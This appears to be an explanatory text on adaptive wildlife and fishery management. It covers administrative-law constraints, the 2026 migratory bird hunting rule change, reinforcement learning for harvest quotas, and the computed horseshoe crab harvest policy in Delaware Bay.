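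In adaptive management, the first decision is meant to be provisional. Suppose a federal agency ran the trout lake and set the catch limit by regulation. After a low spring count, it could repeat the rulemaking procedure, but the closure might come after the fishing season. It could instead close the lake at once, but anglers would lose their chance to object beforehand. Fischman and Ruhl describe this as a mismatch between the flexibility that adaptive management needs and the law's aims of transparency, public participation and finality. Craig and Ruhl (2014) argue in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* that administrative law has to adapt.

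Agencies may leave a poor rule alone because they fear that each adjustment will bring a new lawsuit. The court record only partly supports that fear. The Environmental Defense Fund's review found that courts were generally open to adaptive plans and that judges objected mainly to vague promises. Agencies can also abuse the flexibility that adaptive management gives them. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), Fischman and Ruhl warned agencies not to use it to avoid burdensome procedures or contentious public participation.

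An agency can hold the public debate over the policy instead of each year's decision. It takes comments on the proposed thresholds and options, formally adopts the policy, and then applies it as the counts come in. A decision tool suits this arrangement well because it can compute the policy and apply it the same way every year. The policy's legal force has to come from the agency's adoption of it, and the public needs to understand the policy well enough to comment.

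### The 2026 change to bird hunting rules

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service moved further in this direction in August 2026. Under the old system it had to publish at least four rulemaking documents every year before hunting could begin. From 2018 to 2025 the last of these appeared, on average, seven days before the season. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces them with a memorandum:

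| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Bird surveys and assessment | every year | every year |
| Decision on harvest levels | every year | every year |
| Public meetings of the Service's regulations committee | two a year | two a year |
| Federal documents | at least four rulemaking documents a year | a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision frameworks prescribe a change |
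| Public comment on the limits | on a proposed rule, before the final one | at least 30 days, once the memorandum is out |

The decision frameworks are the agreed procedures and models, such as the policy table for mallards, that turn each year's data into limits. The Service still applies them every year. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), the first memorandum covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29.

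The public can still comment, but later. The Service can revise a memorandum in response, and it may wait until a later notice or memorandum to answer comments it rejects. In a normal cycle it will publish the memorandum by the end of February, months before hunting starts on 1 September. The first memorandum was due by 31 August with a 30-day comment period, so the earliest seasons could open before the period closed.

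The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and its partners saw the change differently. In June 2026 the Service (2026) issued it as a direct final rule because it considered the change noncontroversial and advance notice and comment unnecessary. It published a matching proposal at the same time in case anyone objected. Of the 28 commenters, 26 objected to the three-year cycle, although they generally supported a more efficient process. The other two opposed hunting. The objectors complained that the Service had not assessed the consequences of the cycle or coordinated it with the flyway councils, the state bodies that advise the Service. The Service kept the cycle and replied that it would still decide on harvests every year and publish any changes. It dropped wording about how often its regulations committee needed to meet.

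The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reads the Migratory Bird Treaty Act as giving it broad discretion and not requiring a new rule every year. A court could disagree, but if the reading holds, managers can put a changed harvest decision into effect with much less paperwork, which removes one reason results arrive too late.

Under the new process, the Service can respond to urgent biological concerns by setting stricter limits than a framework prescribes and explaining them in the memorandum. More liberal limits than the framework allows, and any new experimental season, need a full rulemaking. Managers can therefore repeat a familiar option with little effort, but some of the options that might teach them more require a proposed and a final rule.

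Yearly decisions do not always involve learning either. Of the 16 frameworks in use before the change, seven were adaptive and covered ducks. The Service has now added five general frameworks for birds such as geese, swans and coots, and the limits for these birds generally stay the same from year to year.

Managers have followed their computed policies closely. Since 1995 neither the Service nor the flyway councils have recommended departing from the general duck frameworks. The Service reports only two cases in which limits were stricter than a framework prescribed. One was for pintails in 2002 and 2003, after record low numbers. The other was for Atlantic Canada geese in 2022–23, when surveys had been cancelled because of the pandemic and the estimate ranged from 92,000 to 235,000 pairs. Such close adherence is unusual, and it depends on decades of surveys and a formal agreement to accept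 the result.

### What managers in the Delta said

Many agencies work in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, where California's two largest rivers meet, and there is little agreement about who decides. In October 2025 the Delta Science Program, a state body that gives the other agencies scientific support, held its fourth two-yearly forum on adaptive management, with progress as the theme. Its *Adaptive Management Forum 2025 Summary* (2026) is the host's own account and does not count how many projects had changed course. Agency leaders reported new decision-support tools, formal ways to use feedback, and restoration projects large enough to analyse, but they still wanted more flexible permits and money for monitoring.

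The barriers that participants themselves named were unclear directives, inconsistent resources, limited institutional commitment and inconsistent monitoring design. Software could help with monitoring design, for instance by showing which sites and measurements would best distinguish between two explanations. It could also make data easier to share, which participants asked for. But whoever issued an unclear directive has to clarify it, and funders have to commit for longer to make resources consistent.

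In a keynote, the law professor Karrigan Börk proposed dealing with foreseeable surprises before a project starts. Developers and agencies could agree on triggers for contingency measures, build in phases, release a project's benefits in stages and set up financial guarantees. For a wetland, a guarantee might be a fund that pays for clearing invasive plants if monitoring shows they have spread past an agreed area. Managers would then have the money and permission to act on the day they get the result.

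## Reinforcement learning for management decisions

Dynamic programming can handle the duck programme's table of mallards and ponds, but it soon becomes unworkable when managers add more species, age groups or imperfect surveys. A reinforcement learning program tries options in a simulated population, records the results and gradually favours the options that worked best, without scoring every option in every state. This method can handle larger problems, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy, and analysts can judge the policy it finds only by comparing it with others.

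### How a program learns to set a quota

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated fishery small enough to follow by hand. The stock starts at 10 units, the most the water can hold. Each year the stock, s, grows by 0.4 × s × (1 − s/10), shrinks by the catch, and rises or falls slightly at random. Growth is fastest at a stock of 5, which can yield 1 unit a year indefinitely. A harvest of h units earns a profit of 2h − 0.1h², and the boats can't take more than 1.5 units a year.

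The program, which specialists call the agent, starts without the growth equation. It has a table with a row for each of 30 stock levels and a column for each of 21 harvests. Every cell contains a number, Q, which estimates the total discounted profit from taking that harvest at that stock and choosing well from then on. Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The program observes the stock, which is 8, say.
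2. It sets a quota. Usually it picks the harvest with the highest Q in that row. At first it picks one at random 30 per cent of the time, and that share falls to 1 per cent over the run. Suppose it picks 1.2.
3. It receives a reward, here a profit of 2.26, and the stock drops to about 7.4.
4. It adjusts the Q for a harvest of 1.2 at a stock of 8.

The last step uses the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + λ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

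- s is the state the program observed and a is the option it took.
- r is the reward it received.
- s′ is the state that followed, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q in that state's row.
- λ is the discount factor, 0.95 here.
- α is the step size, 0.1 here, which sets how far one year's result can move the estimate.

If the cell contains 36.0 and the highest number in the row for 7.4 is 37.0, the bracket comes to 2.26 + 0.95 × 37.0 − 36.0 = 1.41. The year went better than the table predicted, so the cell rises by a tenth of 1.41, to 36.14. The policy is then to take the harvest with the highest Q at each stock level. Unlike the Bellman equation, the update contains no probabilities for the next state. The program uses the state that followed, and because α is small, good and bad luck average out over many visits.

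Specialists call this a model-free method because it never estimates how the stock grows. A model-based method estimates a system model first and computes a policy from it. The survey ran both kinds for 500 simulated years, 20 times over, and measured how much profit each lost compared with a policy computed from the true equations:

| Method | Profit lost over 500 years |
|---|---|
| Model-based (two versions) | 14 and 15 |
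| Q-learning | 275 |
| Constant harvest of 0.5 | 447 |
| As much as the boats can take | 753 |

The best policy earned about 935. Q-learning earned nearly 30 per cent less than that, and the model-based methods less than 2 per cent less. Q-learning had 630 cells to fill in 500 years, so it could not try every combination even once. The model-based methods mainly had to estimate the growth rate and the size of a full stock, and their estimates of both were within 3 per cent. However, they started with a growth equation of the right form, which no manager of a real fishery can count on. The constant harvest was also a weak benchmark, since it was only half of what the stock could sustain.

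A table becomes impractically large when the state has many variables, so most of the fishery studies use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the survey results and returns a quota. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the network in small steps so that quotas that earned more than expected become more likely. Training can take millions of simulated decisions.

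### Learning in a simulator and learning on a lake

The duck managers learned when weight moved from one system model to another, or when the estimated effect of hunting on survival changed. A model-free program has no such models or estimates, so it has learned something if its policy gets more reward than before. Chapman and colleagues compare such a program to an experienced manager who lowers the duck limit after a bad year without first working out why numbers fell.

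Unlike the manager, who learns from real ducks, the program usually learns from a simulator, which is itself a system model. In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) describe how analysts usually fit the simulator to real stock records and then train the program on it. This moves the structural uncertainty into the simulator without reducing it. However long a program trains on a simulated trout lake, it can't discover whether food or the number of parents limits the real trout.

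The program explores during training, but in use it normally follows the finished policy without adjusting it. Chapman and colleagues liken training to active adaptive management and use to passive adaptive management. But passive managers still update their models after every survey. A finished policy that nobody revises is closer to what Williams and Brown call state-specific management, in which the quota changes with the stock but the assumptions behind it stay fixed. Managers could make the policy adaptive by recording the simulator's prediction before each survey, correcting the simulator when the prediction is wrong, and retraining the program.

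In a simulator, the program can empty the lake thousands of times without doing any harm. On a real stock, picking quotas at random in 30 per cent of years would be unacceptable. Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues (2021), in *MOOR*, point out that the effects of a decision take years to appear and that poor decisions can cause a collapse. Exploring on a real stock amounts to active adaptive management and meets the same objections from the people who would lose catch. Random quotas would also be an inefficient way to do it, because active managers choose the experiments they will learn most from.

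### Quotas and tipping points

In an early demonstration, *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) began with a problem whose answer was known. For a single stock, under certain conditions, the best policy is constant escapement, which means leaving a fixed number of fish in the water and catching the rest. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same result for its harvesting example. Lapeyrolerie and Chapman's program had no growth equation, but over 100 simulated runs it earned as much as the best policy, as far as they could tell.

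The learned policy achieved a good total score but differed slightly from the best policy, leaving somewhat more fish in the water. Its quotas were furthest from the best ones at very large stocks, which the simulation rarely reached. A learned policy is therefore least reliable in situations that were rare in training, and a good total score can hide this weakness.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then used stock assessments from 1986 to 2014 to estimate what the program would have done about the Argentine hake. Actual catches fell only slowly as the stock declined, whereas the program would have set much lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery. The researchers say they can't know whether the stock would have recovered. The learned policy was close to constant escapement, so that simple rule would probably have recommended much the same thing. The example is therefore stronger evidence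 of overfishing than of a need for machine learning.

The second problem had no known answer. An ecosystem withstands slowly worsening conditions, such as rising temperature, until a measure of those conditions passes about 0.215, and then it collapses. It recovers only if managers bring the measure back down to 0.165. The measure starts at 0.19 in the simulation. Managers can spend money to offset the decline, but the cost rises with the square of the effort, so one large effort costs more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

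Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the program with a rule of thumb that spends just enough each year to stop conditions getting worse. Under the rule, the ecosystem stayed close to the threshold, random shocks pushed one run after another over it, and the spending was too small to bring them back. The program's heavy early spending meant it earned less at first, but it was ahead by about the 200th step. In only 3 of 100 runs did the ecosystem decline so far that the learned policy stopped spending on it.

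The rule of thumb was easy to beat because it never moves the ecosystem away from the edge. A rule that spends more until conditions improve to, say, 0.18 and then keeps them there might have closed much of the gap, but the paper did not test one. It noted that kinks in the learned policy showed that policy was not optimal either.

### Comparisons with simple harvest rules

*Pretty darn good control* used a more demanding test. It compared PPO with two rules that fisheries already use, after tuning both by simulation. The rules were constant escapement and constant mortality, which takes the same share of the stock every year. Each run lasted up to 200 years but ended early, with a penalty, if any species came close to extinction.

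| Simulated fishery | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One species | The program finds something close to constant escapement; constant mortality does considerably worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the policies do about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The program does best, then constant mortality |
| The same, while one fished species' growth rate halves over 100 years | The program does best, then constant mortality |

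In these models, a predator eats the two species that people fish. The learned policy looks like constant escapement with a target that changes, and it cuts fishing when the predator becomes scarce. Most runs that ended early did so because the predator nearly died out, and the simple rules did not depend on predator numbers. The program therefore had both a more flexible policy and more information. The comparison did not include a rule that stops fishing when the predator falls below some number, which needs no neural network, so it can't show how much of the gain came from machine learning. The simulated managers also counted every species exactly and carried out every quota perfectly.

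*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test. Carl Walters, who drew the two salmon curves, co-wrote it. Alberta uses a special licence to limit the total harvest of walleye, a freshwater game fish, in about 30 lakes. Walleye occasionally produce a very large generation of young. The simulator has 20 age classes, and in one year out of 40, on average, it produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The simulated surveys have a typical error of 10 per cent.

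Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained their networks for 6 million simulated years, which took a little under two hours on one graphics processor. They then scored five policies on three aims, over 500 runs of 1,000 years each:

| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of the stock | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
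| The same rule with its three numbers tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, from the size of the stock | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, from the size of the stock and the mean weight of the fish | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The precautionary rule bans fishing below one stock level, allows the full rate above another, and raises the rate steadily as the stock grows between the two. A tuned version of the rule did as well on total catch and steady catch as the policies found by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a briefing from Michigan State University's Quantitative Fisheries Center, acknowledges that on these aims the method was "unable to outperform classic solutions". The default rule scored about 10 per cent below its tuned version on total catch, so a manager who uses it could gain a lot by adjusting three numbers.

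The results differed for trophy fishing, where only fish older than ten years counted. The learned policy that used mean weight scored about 30 per cent more than any other. The one that used only stock size did no better than taking a constant share, so the gain depended on measuring mean weight. When a large generation of young fish arrives, mean weight drops and the policy that uses it stops fishing. It lets that generation grow for roughly 8 to 15 years, then takes up to three-quarters of the catchable fish in a burst. Walters showed in 1969 that such pulses can be the best way to fish when boats can't avoid catching fish of all ages.

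Anglers might not accept years without a harvest in exchange for a better total. When the stock is already large, the policy also lowers the fishing rate as the stock grows further, which would be hard to explain at a public meeting. As in the predator example, a simple rule might do nearly as well, perhaps one that opens the lake only when the mean weight passes some threshold. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that no standard rule of that type exists. The learned policy could be most useful as a guide to designing one.

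Researchers are also applying reinforcement learning to land conservation. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) uses PPO for systematic conservation planning, the choice of which places to protect. Its program estimates the whole spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, because a plan with a good average can still carry a serious risk of losing a species.

### Learning from old records

A program could also learn from managers' past decisions without a simulator, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Chapman and colleagues cite its use on hospital records of sepsis, where the learned treatment policy was estimated to reduce deaths by 1.8 to 3.7 per cent. They acknowledge that few environmental programmes have such extensive data.

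Many fisheries record their catch and fishing effort, such as the days boats spend at sea. MOOR uses 50 years of such records to estimate a fishery's growth rate, its starting stock, the most fish the water can hold and how easily boats catch them. It then computes a policy from these estimates. Ju and colleagues tested it on simulated fisheries. In the worst case, three of the four estimates were off by about 10 per cent, but the policy earned only 3.5 per cent less than the best one.

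Those records had no noise, and fishing effort varied at random from year to year. A follow-up paper, *Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management* (Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, 2023), added noise, missing years and a growth equation of the wrong form. The method still reached 85 per cent of the best possible value when the noise was moderate and past effort had varied enough. When past effort had varied little, the method often produced poor policies.

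Two invented stocks show why. Both follow MOOR's growth equation, with the same growth rate of 1.3, and both have had the same fishing effort every year for decades:

| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Most fish the water can hold | 10,000 tonnes | 6,550 tonnes |
| Share of the stock caught at the usual effort | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly catch at the usual effort | 397 tonnes | 397 tonnes |
| Yearly catch if effort doubles | 606 tonnes | 364 tonnes |

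The records are identical, so no algorithm can use them to determine whether the fleet should grow. The duck programme's records have a similar gap because of its long run of liberal seasons.

The same gap affects off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would have done from data collected under an old one. A common method gives each past result a weight:

w = (probability that the new policy takes the option) / (probability that the old policy took it)

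Suppose managers had chosen duck seasons by lottery, with a one-in-five chance of a restrictive season each year. To estimate the average result of a restrictive season, an analyst would give each restrictive year a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and every other year a weight of zero, then average the weighted results over all the years. If managers never chose a restrictive season, there would be no restrictive years to count and the formula would divide by zero. A policy that runs for several years is even harder to evaluate, because the lottery would produce five restrictive seasons in a row only once in 3,125 tries on average.

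Managers choose actions in response to conditions, not at random. For example, they restrict hunting when ducks are scarce, so an analyst who ignored their reasons could mistakenly blame the short season for the low numbers. Analysts can correct for reasons that appear in the records, but correcting for unrecorded reasons is much harder.

A system model can predict what an untried option would have done. In a small synthetic test in the economics survey, a model that left out one interaction underestimated a policy's value by 0.072, on a true value of about 2.3. Combining the model with importance weights cut the error to 0.002, but this worked only because the old policy had sometimes chosen each option. If managers have used a single option for decades, estimates for the others depend entirely on the model's assumptions. Deliberately varying management for a few seasons would help more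 than a better algorithm.

### When the simulator is wrong

A policy that does well in a simulator can fail on the real system, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Chapman and colleagues warn that a program trained in one environment rarely works well after even small changes to that environment. The program may fit irrelevant details, such as the units of measurement or the length of a run.

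The trout lake shows how this could happen. If the angling club wrote the simulator, the program would learn to allow a catch of 4,000 every year. In the club's model, without random weather, the stock never falls below 6,000 whatever the program does, so the program would never be trained on a smaller stock. If the biologists were right about the real lake, the count would fall to about 6,700 after one season and 3,000 after two. The next quota would then depend on how the network extrapolated from larger stocks. It might well be another 4,000, which would empty the lake.

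One remedy is to train the program in many simulators, and Chapman and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Curriculum learning arranges different environments in an efficient order. In adversarial learning, a second program changes the environment to make the first one fail.

Suppose the trout program trains half the time in the club's simulator and half in the biologists'. If it receives only this year's count, it has to find one compromise that works tolerably in both. If it also receives last year's count and catch, it can respond differently in each. After a catch of 4,000 from a full lake, the stock is 8,000 in the club's simulator and about 6,700 in the biologists'. The program could then learn to allow 4,000 once, continue if the next count is near 8,000, and close the lake for about four seasons to refill if it is near 6,700. If the biologists are right, the lake yields 4,000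 trout over those five seasons, compared with 5,000 under a cautious limit of 1,000 a season. If the club is right, it yields 3,000 more each season than under that limit. This policy is active adaptive management, although nobody calculated any model weights.

A set of simulators, like a set of rival system models, covers only the possibilities that someone thought to include. If none of the simulators includes disease, training on a thousand of them would not prepare the program for an outbreak.

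The published fishery studies have barely tested this remedy. In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues left it for future work because of the computing it needs, though they thought real fisheries would probably require it. They did vary the simulator's parameters at random, with a standard deviation of up to 20 per cent, and the program kept its advantage over constant escapement. But they retrained the program and retuned the constant escapement rule for every new set of parameters. The test therefore shows that the advantage doesn't depend on one particular set of parameters, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on one fishery would work on a slightly different one. Ju and colleagues did test for that, by computing the policy from the estimated fishery and scoring it on the true one. The earlier studies they discuss had scored policies on the same model that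 produced them.

### Promise, risk and the case for simple rules

Chapman and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most promising for problems that managers now simplify heavily. A duck-hunting policy could respond to land use, climate and extreme weather as well as to counts of mallards and ponds, and it could close particular areas at particular times. They also list methods that could help with other difficulties, including programs that weigh several objectives and programs that hand the decision to a person when the outcome is too uncertain. They do not claim that reinforcement learning will easily solve non-stationarity.

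They also warn that someone has to choose what the simulator includes, which actions the program can take and what earns a reward, and that these choices can change who benefits. If a program found its policy by trial and error, it may be unclear who is responsible when a stock collapses. They also worry that the need for computing power and expertise will shift control from government agencies to technology companies. The concern about computing power looks weak for problems of this size, since the walleye policies took less than two hours to train on one processor. But an agency without the expertise would still depend on whoever wrote the simulator.

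Part of the case for simple rules is that they perform well. On a single stock, constant escapement is the best policy under standard assumptions, so a learned policy can at most match it. On the walleye lakes, a tuned rule with three numbers matched neural networks with a few thousand parameters on both common aims. Learning clearly did better only when the state or the aim was more complicated, and in those cases nobody tested a simple rule that had the same information.

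People can also check a simple rule. An angler can look up this year's count and work out whether the lake should open, and courts have favoured plans with explicit thresholds. A learned policy with only one or two inputs is nearly as easy to check, because an agency can print it as a graph or a table, much like the one for ducks. The agency can't do this for a policy with ten inputs, and reinforcement learning has the most to offer on problems with many inputs.

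None of these studies reports an agency that sets harvests or chooses protected areas with a policy learned this way, although a 2005 paper proposed reinforcement learning for wildlife decisions. Alberta's walleye managers set their limits from indicators they measure in autumn netting surveys. Managers on Delaware Bay do have a computed harvest policy for horseshoe crabs, but it comes from a related method, approximate dynamic programming.

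## A computed harvest policy in use: horseshoe crabs and red knots

Horseshoe crabs come ashore in Delaware Bay each spring to lay their eggs. Red knots, shorebirds on their way from South America to the Arctic, stop there to eat the eggs, while fishermen catch the crabs for bait. Since 2012 the managers of the crab fishery have used a computed policy to balance the catch against the birds' need for food, and in 2022 they switched to computing it with approximate dynamic programming. The new calculation allows a limited catch of female crabs, but the managers have refused to permit one ever since.

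### Bait, blood and eggs

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the coastal states manage shared stocks, sets the limits by a vote of its Horseshoe Crab Management Board. Its overview of the framework (ASMFC 2022) lists three ways people kill the crabs. Fishermen use them to bait traps for eels and conch. Other fisheries catch them by accident and throw some back dead. Biomedical companies draw their blood and release them, and ASMFC assumes that 15 per cent of those released die. The blood clots in the presence of bacterial toxins, so it can reveal contaminated drugs.

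The argument is mostly about female crabs, which lay the eggs and also make better bait because they are larger and attract more eels and conch. About 128,000 red knots a year stopped in the bay in 1981–83, compared with about 46,000 in 2011–24, according to the *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) by Compass Resource Management, a consulting firm that ran talks among the interest groups. The US government listed the bird as threatened in 2014.

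### From five packages to a formula

Under the 2012 framework, managers chose each year among five harvest packages, each with a fixed limit for males and for females. They used dynamic programming to pick the package based on the numbers of crabs and red knots. To protect the birds, the framework effectively set the female harvest to zero if the predicted number of red knots was below 81,900 or the number of crabs was below 11.2 million, according to the peer review in *2021 Revision to the Adaptive Resource Management Framework and Peer Review Report* (Sweka, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). The framework never allowed a female harvest, and since 2013 the limit has been 500,000 males.

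The software was one reason for the revision because it no longer ran on current operating systems, handled uncertainty poorly, and did not let managers change the packages or set the male and female limits separately.

The population models also had problems. The crab model relied on survival and growth figures from other regions and included young stages that nobody surveys. The red knot model sorted birds by whether they reached 180 grams before flying on, and became unstable when analysts added post-2009 data.

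The framework also included competing models of how crabs affect the birds' weight gain and survival, each with a model weight. Nobody ever updated the model weights, so for about a decade the adaptive management programme left out the step in which managers learn which model is right.

### Two linked population models

The revised framework estimates the crab population from three trawl surveys and the number of crabs that people kill. Surveys alone show only whether crabs are becoming more or less common, so the number killed is needed to estimate how many there are. For example, if taking a million crabs lowered the survey catches by a tenth and nothing else changed, the stock must have been about 10 million. The estimate for 2019 was 21.9 million males and 9.4 million females.

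The red knot estimate comes from an integrated population model, like the one for mallards, that combines aerial and ground counts with repeat sightings of marked birds. The model estimates adult survival at about 93 per cent a year and links higher crab numbers to higher survival. The analysts found no such link between crab numbers and the recruitment of young birds. Snow cover on the Arctic breeding grounds had no significant effect.

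The program simulates the future of both populations together. The harvest changes the number of crabs, which affects the birds' survival.

### The reward

The objective function, or reward, has three terms:

R = U_c + U_k + U_c × U_k

U_c is the utility of the crab harvest, meaning how much people value a catch of that size, and U_k is the utility of the number of red knots. The last term adds a bonus for doing well on both, so a policy can't reach the highest reward through the harvest or the birds alone.

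U_k is zero until the birds reach 90 per cent of the old threshold of 81,900, which is about 73,700. It then rises in a straight line to 1 at 81,900. In U_c, one female counts as much as two males. The largest harvest allowed is 500,000 males and 210,000 females, which is worth as much as 920,000 males. If U_c is proportional to that value and reaches 1 at the largest harvest, one year's reward is:

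| Red knots | U_k | Reward, 500,000 males only | Reward, largest harvest of both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46,000 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 77,800 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 81,900 or more | 1 | 2.09 | 3.00 |

The first row is close to the present situation. The birds add nothing to the reward there, and they would still add nothing if their number fell from 46,000 to 10,000. The reward for a single year therefore gives no reason to leave any females in the water. The only reason to limit the catch is that a smaller one now may mean more crabs to harvest later and perhaps enough red knots to raise U_k above zero. The strength of that reason depends on how much the birds benefit from crabs in the linked models, which is the main scientific dispute.

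### Approximate dynamic programming

Exact dynamic programming would have to score every option in every state. The crab model tracks newly mature and older crabs of each sex, so with the red knots the state has five numbers. Dividing each number into 50 classes would give about 312 million states. Setting harvest limits in steps of 10,000 crabs would give more than 1,100 combinations of male and female harvest, so each time step would require about 350 billion scores.

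Approximate dynamic programming methods avoid building the full table. Some approximate the value of each state with a formula. Others, including the one used for Delaware Bay, write the policy itself as a formula and search for the version that works best.

For the trout lake, such a formula might be "allow a catch of a fraction a of all trout above b". A program could start with a = 0.5 and b = 6,000, simulate the lake a thousand times and average the rewards. It would then change a or b, simulate again, and keep the change if the average rose. The program has to find only two numbers, however finely the managers count the trout. But it searches only rules of that form, and a rule of another form might do better.

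On Delaware Bay, the program runs thousands of simulations of crabs and birds and looks for the formulas with the highest average reward. The simulations allow for uncertainty about survival, recruitment and other biological quantities, so the formulas have to work across a range of possible futures. This produces two "harvest policy functions", one for each sex of crab. Each year, managers enter the latest estimates of crabs and red knots, and each function gives a harvest limit, which can be any number up to the maximum. Managers can round the limits to avoid small yearly changes.

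Like the reinforcement learning in the walleye study, this method improves a policy by trying it in a simulator, with no guarantee that the result is the best possible. The main difference is that the walleye program adjusted a neural network, whereas the crab analysts chose formulas that use only the population estimates, so managers can plot them as a chart. Someone was also in charge of the simulator and had to keep it current. The peer reviewers asked for yearly updates of the population estimates at first and a new optimisation every five to ten years. A learned policy could have the same schedule, but none of the fishery studies in the last section had got far enough to need one.

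Compass Resource Management reports that even with a chart, people still perceived the framework as a "black box". Outsiders cannot see part of the calculation because the number of crabs that biomedical companies collect in the region is confidential. ASMFC developed the revision with figures for the whole coast, which made its population estimates too high, and left the official runs to someone with access to the regional data.

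### The output and the refusals

With the data for 2019, the program's output was a harvest of 500,000 males and 144,803 females, or about 2.3 per cent of the estimated males and 1.5 per cent of the females. The reviewers accepted a natural mortality rate of 0.30, which means that about 26 per cent of adult crabs die each year from natural causes.

The board adopted the revised framework in November 2022. The framework's output that year allowed a female harvest for the first time, but the board limited the harvest to males because of "overwhelming public support" for a ban on harvesting females, according to ASMFC's timeline. SeafoodSource's *ASMFC bans female horseshoe crab bait harvest in Delaware Bay* reported that the output for 2025 was 175,000 females and that the board again allowed none.

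In May 2025 the board approved an addendum to its management plan that lets it set male-only harvest limits for up to three years at a time. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Approves Addendum IX* describes this as a response to workshop participants who wanted an interim solution while the framework was under review. In October 2025 the board set the yearly limits for 2026 and 2027 at 500,000 males and no females, according to ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Sets Male-Only Bait Harvest Specifications for Horseshoe Crabs* (2025).

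On paper, refusing the 175,000 females in the 2025 output gives up about 41 per cent of the harvest's total value, if each female is worth two males. The real loss is smaller, because the bait market has been weak and fishermen have caught far less than their limit since about 2020.

A computed harvest is the best one only for the reward function that people gave the program. Many people in the region object to killing any female crabs while the red knot is threatened, but the analysts had not included that value in the function. The board was applying it when it did not follow the computed result. Some participants in the later talks felt that ignoring the result wasted years of work on the framework.

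The ban probably prevents little learning, unlike the long run of liberal duck seasons. Between 2023 and 2024 the estimated number of females fell from 20.65 million to 19.38 million, a drop about seven times as large as the proposed catch of 175,000 females. With changes of that size, managers could not detect the effect of the catch for many years.

### How much the birds depend on the crabs

Conservation groups dispute the science as well as the values. Defenders of Wildlife, a US conservation group, argued that the technical model "vastly understates red knots' reliance on horseshoe crabs". A critique commissioned by conservation groups claimed that the model predicts red knots would increase even if there were no crabs.

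The red knot model's structure makes such a result possible. If 93 per cent of adults survive each year, seven new birds for every hundred adults are enough to keep the population steady. In the model, crabs affect survival but not recruitment. If the estimated effect on survival is small, even a total loss of crabs may not push deaths above the number of new birds.

That forecast is not credible if the birds need the eggs, but its implications for the harvest are less clear. The lowest estimate of females in the record is 3.77 million, in 2006, so a forecast for zero crabs goes far beyond the data. A model can be badly wrong there and still roughly right at 10 or 20 million, where managers are making decisions. When asked why the harvest formulas behave oddly at very low numbers, the modellers similarly explained that they had fitted the model to historical data and that it never predicts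 a population near zero.

Four outside scientists reviewed the revision over three days in November 2021 and judged it suitable for management advice. They called the new red knot model a significant improvement and approximate dynamic programming "an excellent choice". They also had several reservations:

- Three recent estimates of adult red knot survival spanned a range of 12 per cent. In a long-lived bird, adult survival matters more than anything else to the population's future.
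- The analysts had based future crab recruitment on 2013–2019, when it was high. The reviewers wanted them to use a longer record.
- The birds had been staying in the bay for shorter periods, which might mean that their link to the crabs was weakening.
- The analysts had examined one effect of climate change, snow cover, and should not overstate that.

The reviewers also recommended calculating the expected value of perfect information, which would help identify the uncertainties, and so the parts of the dispute, that could change the harvest.

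Two members of the groups working on the revision filed objections. Wendy Walsh of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service argued that the new red knot utility did not reflect what stakeholders had agreed in 2009 and would lead to an immediate female harvest. The reviewers thought the cause was instead the new reward function, which permits a female harvest even when the red knot utility is zero. They warned the analysts to check that stakeholders wanted this, since the analysts had not been able to convene a stakeholder group for the revision.

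Objections from Lawrence Niles, of the Conserve Wildlife Foundation of New Jersey, led to a debate about horseshoe crab eggs. Red knots eat the eggs, but the model relates the birds' survival directly to the number of crabs. The modellers replied that egg counts on New Jersey beaches are a poor guide to the total supply, because good beaches have eroded and crabs move to others. The reviewers agreed that the egg data were hard to use, but recommended more work on how egg density relates to the birds' survival.

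The modellers' answer also weakens their own case a little. If beaches are disappearing, more crabs offshore may not mean more eggs within reach of the birds. That would fit the record, in which the estimated number of female crabs increased about fivefold between 2006 and 2024 while the number of red knots stayed near 45,000 from 2011 onwards. But the record would also fit if the birds already had enough eggs and something else, such as conditions in South America or the Arctic, was limiting their numbers. A critic who doubts the crab estimates could offer a third explanation, that the crabs did not increase as much as estimated. Another year of male-only harvest will not show which explanation is right, though surveys of eggs and beaches might.

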